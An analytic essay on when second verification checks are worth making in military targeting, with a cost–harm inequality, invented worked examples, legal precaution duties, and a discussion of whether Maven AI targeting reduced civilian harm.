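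A second channel also rejects some real military targets. The loss is small if the staff can look again the next day, but large if the target has left by then.

The check can also endanger the people who make it. During the Kosovo campaign, NATO aircraft often flew above 15,000 feet to avoid air defenses, which made it harder for pilots to see the ground. The committee that reviewed the campaign saw nothing inherently unlawful in flying that high, but said commanders still had to take practicable steps to tell military targets from civilian ones. Drones or satellites can sometimes provide the second look without risking anyone, which makes verification feasible in cases where it once wasn't.

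Recent Pentagon policy gives delay more weight. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo on defenses against drones that tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. The memo concerns approvals to field equipment and doesn't change the rules for using it. If one service has already tested a component, the memo requires the others to use those results to speed up their own approvals. This avoids pointless repetition, but it can remove an independent check, because two approvals based on the same test provide only one piece of evidence.

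### Comparing the costs with the harm avoided

A simple inequality puts these quantities together. A second check is worth making if

p·d·H > (1 − p)·f·M + D

- p is the chance that the proposed target is wrong, given everything the reviewer already knows.
- d is the chance that the check catches the mistake if there is one.
- H is the harm of striking the wrong target.
- f is the false rejection rate, meaning the chance that the check rejects a valid target.
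- M is the cost of missing a valid target.
- D is the cost of the delay, including the use of scarce sensors and any added risk to one's own forces.

The left side is the average harm that the check prevents, and the right side is the average loss that it causes. The inequality assumes that the staff cancel the strike whenever the check gives a negative result.

Testing a check on randomly planted errors can easily overstate d. The correlated check in the earlier example caught 91 percent of planted errors but only 44 percent of the chain's own errors, so its d is 0.44.

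The table gives two examples, a fixed building and an apparent missile heading for a ship. All the numbers are invented, and harm is measured in expected deaths so that both sides of the comparison use the same unit. If the missile is real, waiting 20 seconds for a second sensor lowers the chance of shooting it down, which leads to six more deaths on average.

| | Fixed building | Apparent missile, few friendly aircraft about | Apparent missile, near an airline route |
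|---|---|---|---|
| p, chance the target is wrong | 3% | 1% | 10% |
| d, chance the check catches it | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| H, harm of a wrong strike | 50 | 200 | 200 |
| f, false rejection rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| M, cost of a missed valid target | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| D, cost of delay | 0.1 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| Harm prevented, p·d·H | 1.35 | 1.8 | 18 |
| Cost, (1 − p)·f·M + D | 0.34 | 7.4 | 6.75 |
| Worth checking? | Yes | No | Yes |

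For the building, the check prevents about four times as much harm as it causes, and it would still be worthwhile if only one such proposal in 120 were wrong. M could be even lower if the staff responded to an objection by looking again instead of cancelling.

The missile case depends mainly on p, the chance that the object is an airliner. With these numbers, waiting is worthwhile once p passes 4 percent. A crew under attack in the Strait of Hormuz, with an airport nearby and a timetable on board, should estimate p well above that, while p may be well below it in mid-ocean. A crew that underestimates p will fire early and believe it is justified. The false belief on the Gettysburg that every friendly aircraft had already landed would have put p near zero.

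Most of the loss from checking in the missile case comes from delay. If the second sensor were already running, with its reading beside the track, D would disappear. The check would then cause a loss of about 1.5 and prevent one of 1.8, so the sensor would be worth consulting even in mid-ocean. This is a reason to do the slow work, testing the IFF equipment and loading the airline timetable, before anything appears on the radar.

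### Why the law is not this sum

A commander may still break the law after satisfying the inequality, or by skipping a check because the inequality was not satisfied. For example, if the clinic is empty at night and H counts only deaths, H is close to zero and no check is worth making under the inequality. But the building is still a civilian object, and the duty to verify still applies.

A commander could also use this calculation to justify a careless strike if the possible target were valuable enough. If the barracks might contain an important general, the commander could set M at 500, which would raise the expected loss from a false rejection to about 24, far above the 1.35 deaths that the check prevents. Under the rule of proportionality, commanders weigh military advantage against expected harm to civilians only when they attack a military objective. The rule doesn't permit an attack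 on a building that is probably civilian because of what would be gained if it were military.

The delay D also depends partly on the attacker's own choices. An army that has cut its civilian-harm team to one person, or started a campaign before its analysts had new images, will find every check slow. The inequality takes that delay as given, but a court could ask why the checks were slow, since commanders have to set up an adequate system for gathering intelligence.

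The two overlap because "feasible" includes military considerations, so a lawyer assessing the missile case would consider the same 20 seconds. The calculation is most useful once a staff has accepted the duty and must decide which of several lawful checks to make first and where to send the 40 flights.

### When the channels disagree

A second channel needs a rule for what happens when it contradicts the proposal. The rule could require staff to stop the strike, look for a third source, or let the reviewer decide. Without one, people will settle the disagreement in a hurry, with the machine's label in front of them.

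Suppose a second channel with the error rates in the table checks 1,000 proposals for fixed buildings, 30 of which are wrong. On average, it flags 27 of the wrong proposals and 48.5 of the valid ones, so nearly two thirds of its flags are mistaken even though it is a good check. The example also assumes a third source that is right 90 percent of the time and errs independently. The reviewer adopts the machine's label 40 percent of the time, roughly as participants in the automation experiments seem to have done, and otherwise judges correctly 90 percent of the time.

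| Rule after an objection | Wrong targets struck | Valid targets not struck | Extra observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stop | 3 | 48.5 | 0 |
| Follow a third source | 5.7 | 4.9 | 75.5 |
| Let the reviewer decide | 15.4 | 2.9 | 0 |

Stopping protects civilians best, and for a building it may delay the strike by little more than a few days. But it also gives the enemy an incentive to plant false objections, such as invented clinics on a public map. Using a third source recovers most of the valid targets with about 76 extra observations, far fewer than checking all 1,000 sites again. But if the wrong labels all came from outdated database entries and the third source used the same entries, the staff would strike all 30 mislabeled sites.

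The reviewer did worst here because of the assumed 40 percent. A reviewer who records a judgment before seeing the label should do better, and people can recognize things that a fixed rule misses, such as an objection from a sensor that broke down an hour ago. One way to keep that advantage is to let the reviewer stop a strike without anyone else's approval, but require a third source or a senior officer's signed reasons to proceed over an objection. The counter-drone memo instead requires anyone who rejects a request to sign an explanation.

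A strike on a fixed building should stay on hold until the third source has reported. Article 57 supports this, because the attacker must suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, and an unresolved objection from a good source is at least a reason to doubt that it is. An incoming missile leaves no time for a third source, so the crew needs a rule set in advance. A sensible rule would treat a valid friendly reply as a reason to hold fire, and a missing confirmation as no reason to fire or to hold fire.

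### Does faster targeting itself reduce harm?

If AI made wrong strikes rare, p would fall and many second checks would no longer be worth the delay. Supporters of AI targeting argue that it already makes strikes more accurate and reduces harm to civilians. The April doctrine predicts that advances in AI will improve targeting and enable precise strikes at long range.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published on November 18, 2026, for Airwars, which tracks civilian harm, disputes the claim. It examines Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's image-recognition models in December 2017, and concludes that civilian harm rose after the models arrived. The version in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, adds that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

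The finding is a good reason not to treat the benefit as established. It is weaker evidence that Maven caused the increase in civilian deaths, because two other changes at about the same time could each have caused an increase without any AI. In March 2017, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which relaxed the requirement of near certainty that no civilian would be hurt. The number of American strikes then rose from about 35 in 2017 to more than 60 in 2019.

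The cleanest baseline would be the period after the rules changed and before Maven arrived, but that covers only about eight months and a few dozen strikes. One strike that killed a family could reverse the result. Deaths in areas held by the militant group al-Shabaab are also hard to count. Outsiders can't compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, because the military keeps secret which ones used it. Just Security's proposed disclosure rule would reveal part of this information, but a fair comparison would also need data on the strikes that harmed nobody.

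Even if AI makes each strike more accurate, total harm can rise. If 100 strikes have an error rate of 4 percent, four hit the wrong target. If software halves the error rate but lets the military carry out 300 strikes, six do. Whether faster targeting reduces harm therefore depends on the number of strikes as well as the accuracy of each one.

Shabibi also describes a strike in the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most surveillance focused on his compound. About 300 meters away, Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat. Barakat told NPR that they were farm laborers driving home from an olive press. The military rejected his claim of civilian harm, and the Pentagon never released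 the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly found a vehicle, but nobody established who was in it. Without the detection, there might have been no strike. The commander may have had only moments to decide, with special forces on the ground nearby, so D could have been high. But the sensors that could have provided a second look were pointed at the compound, so no camera was free to check the additional target that faster detection had produced.
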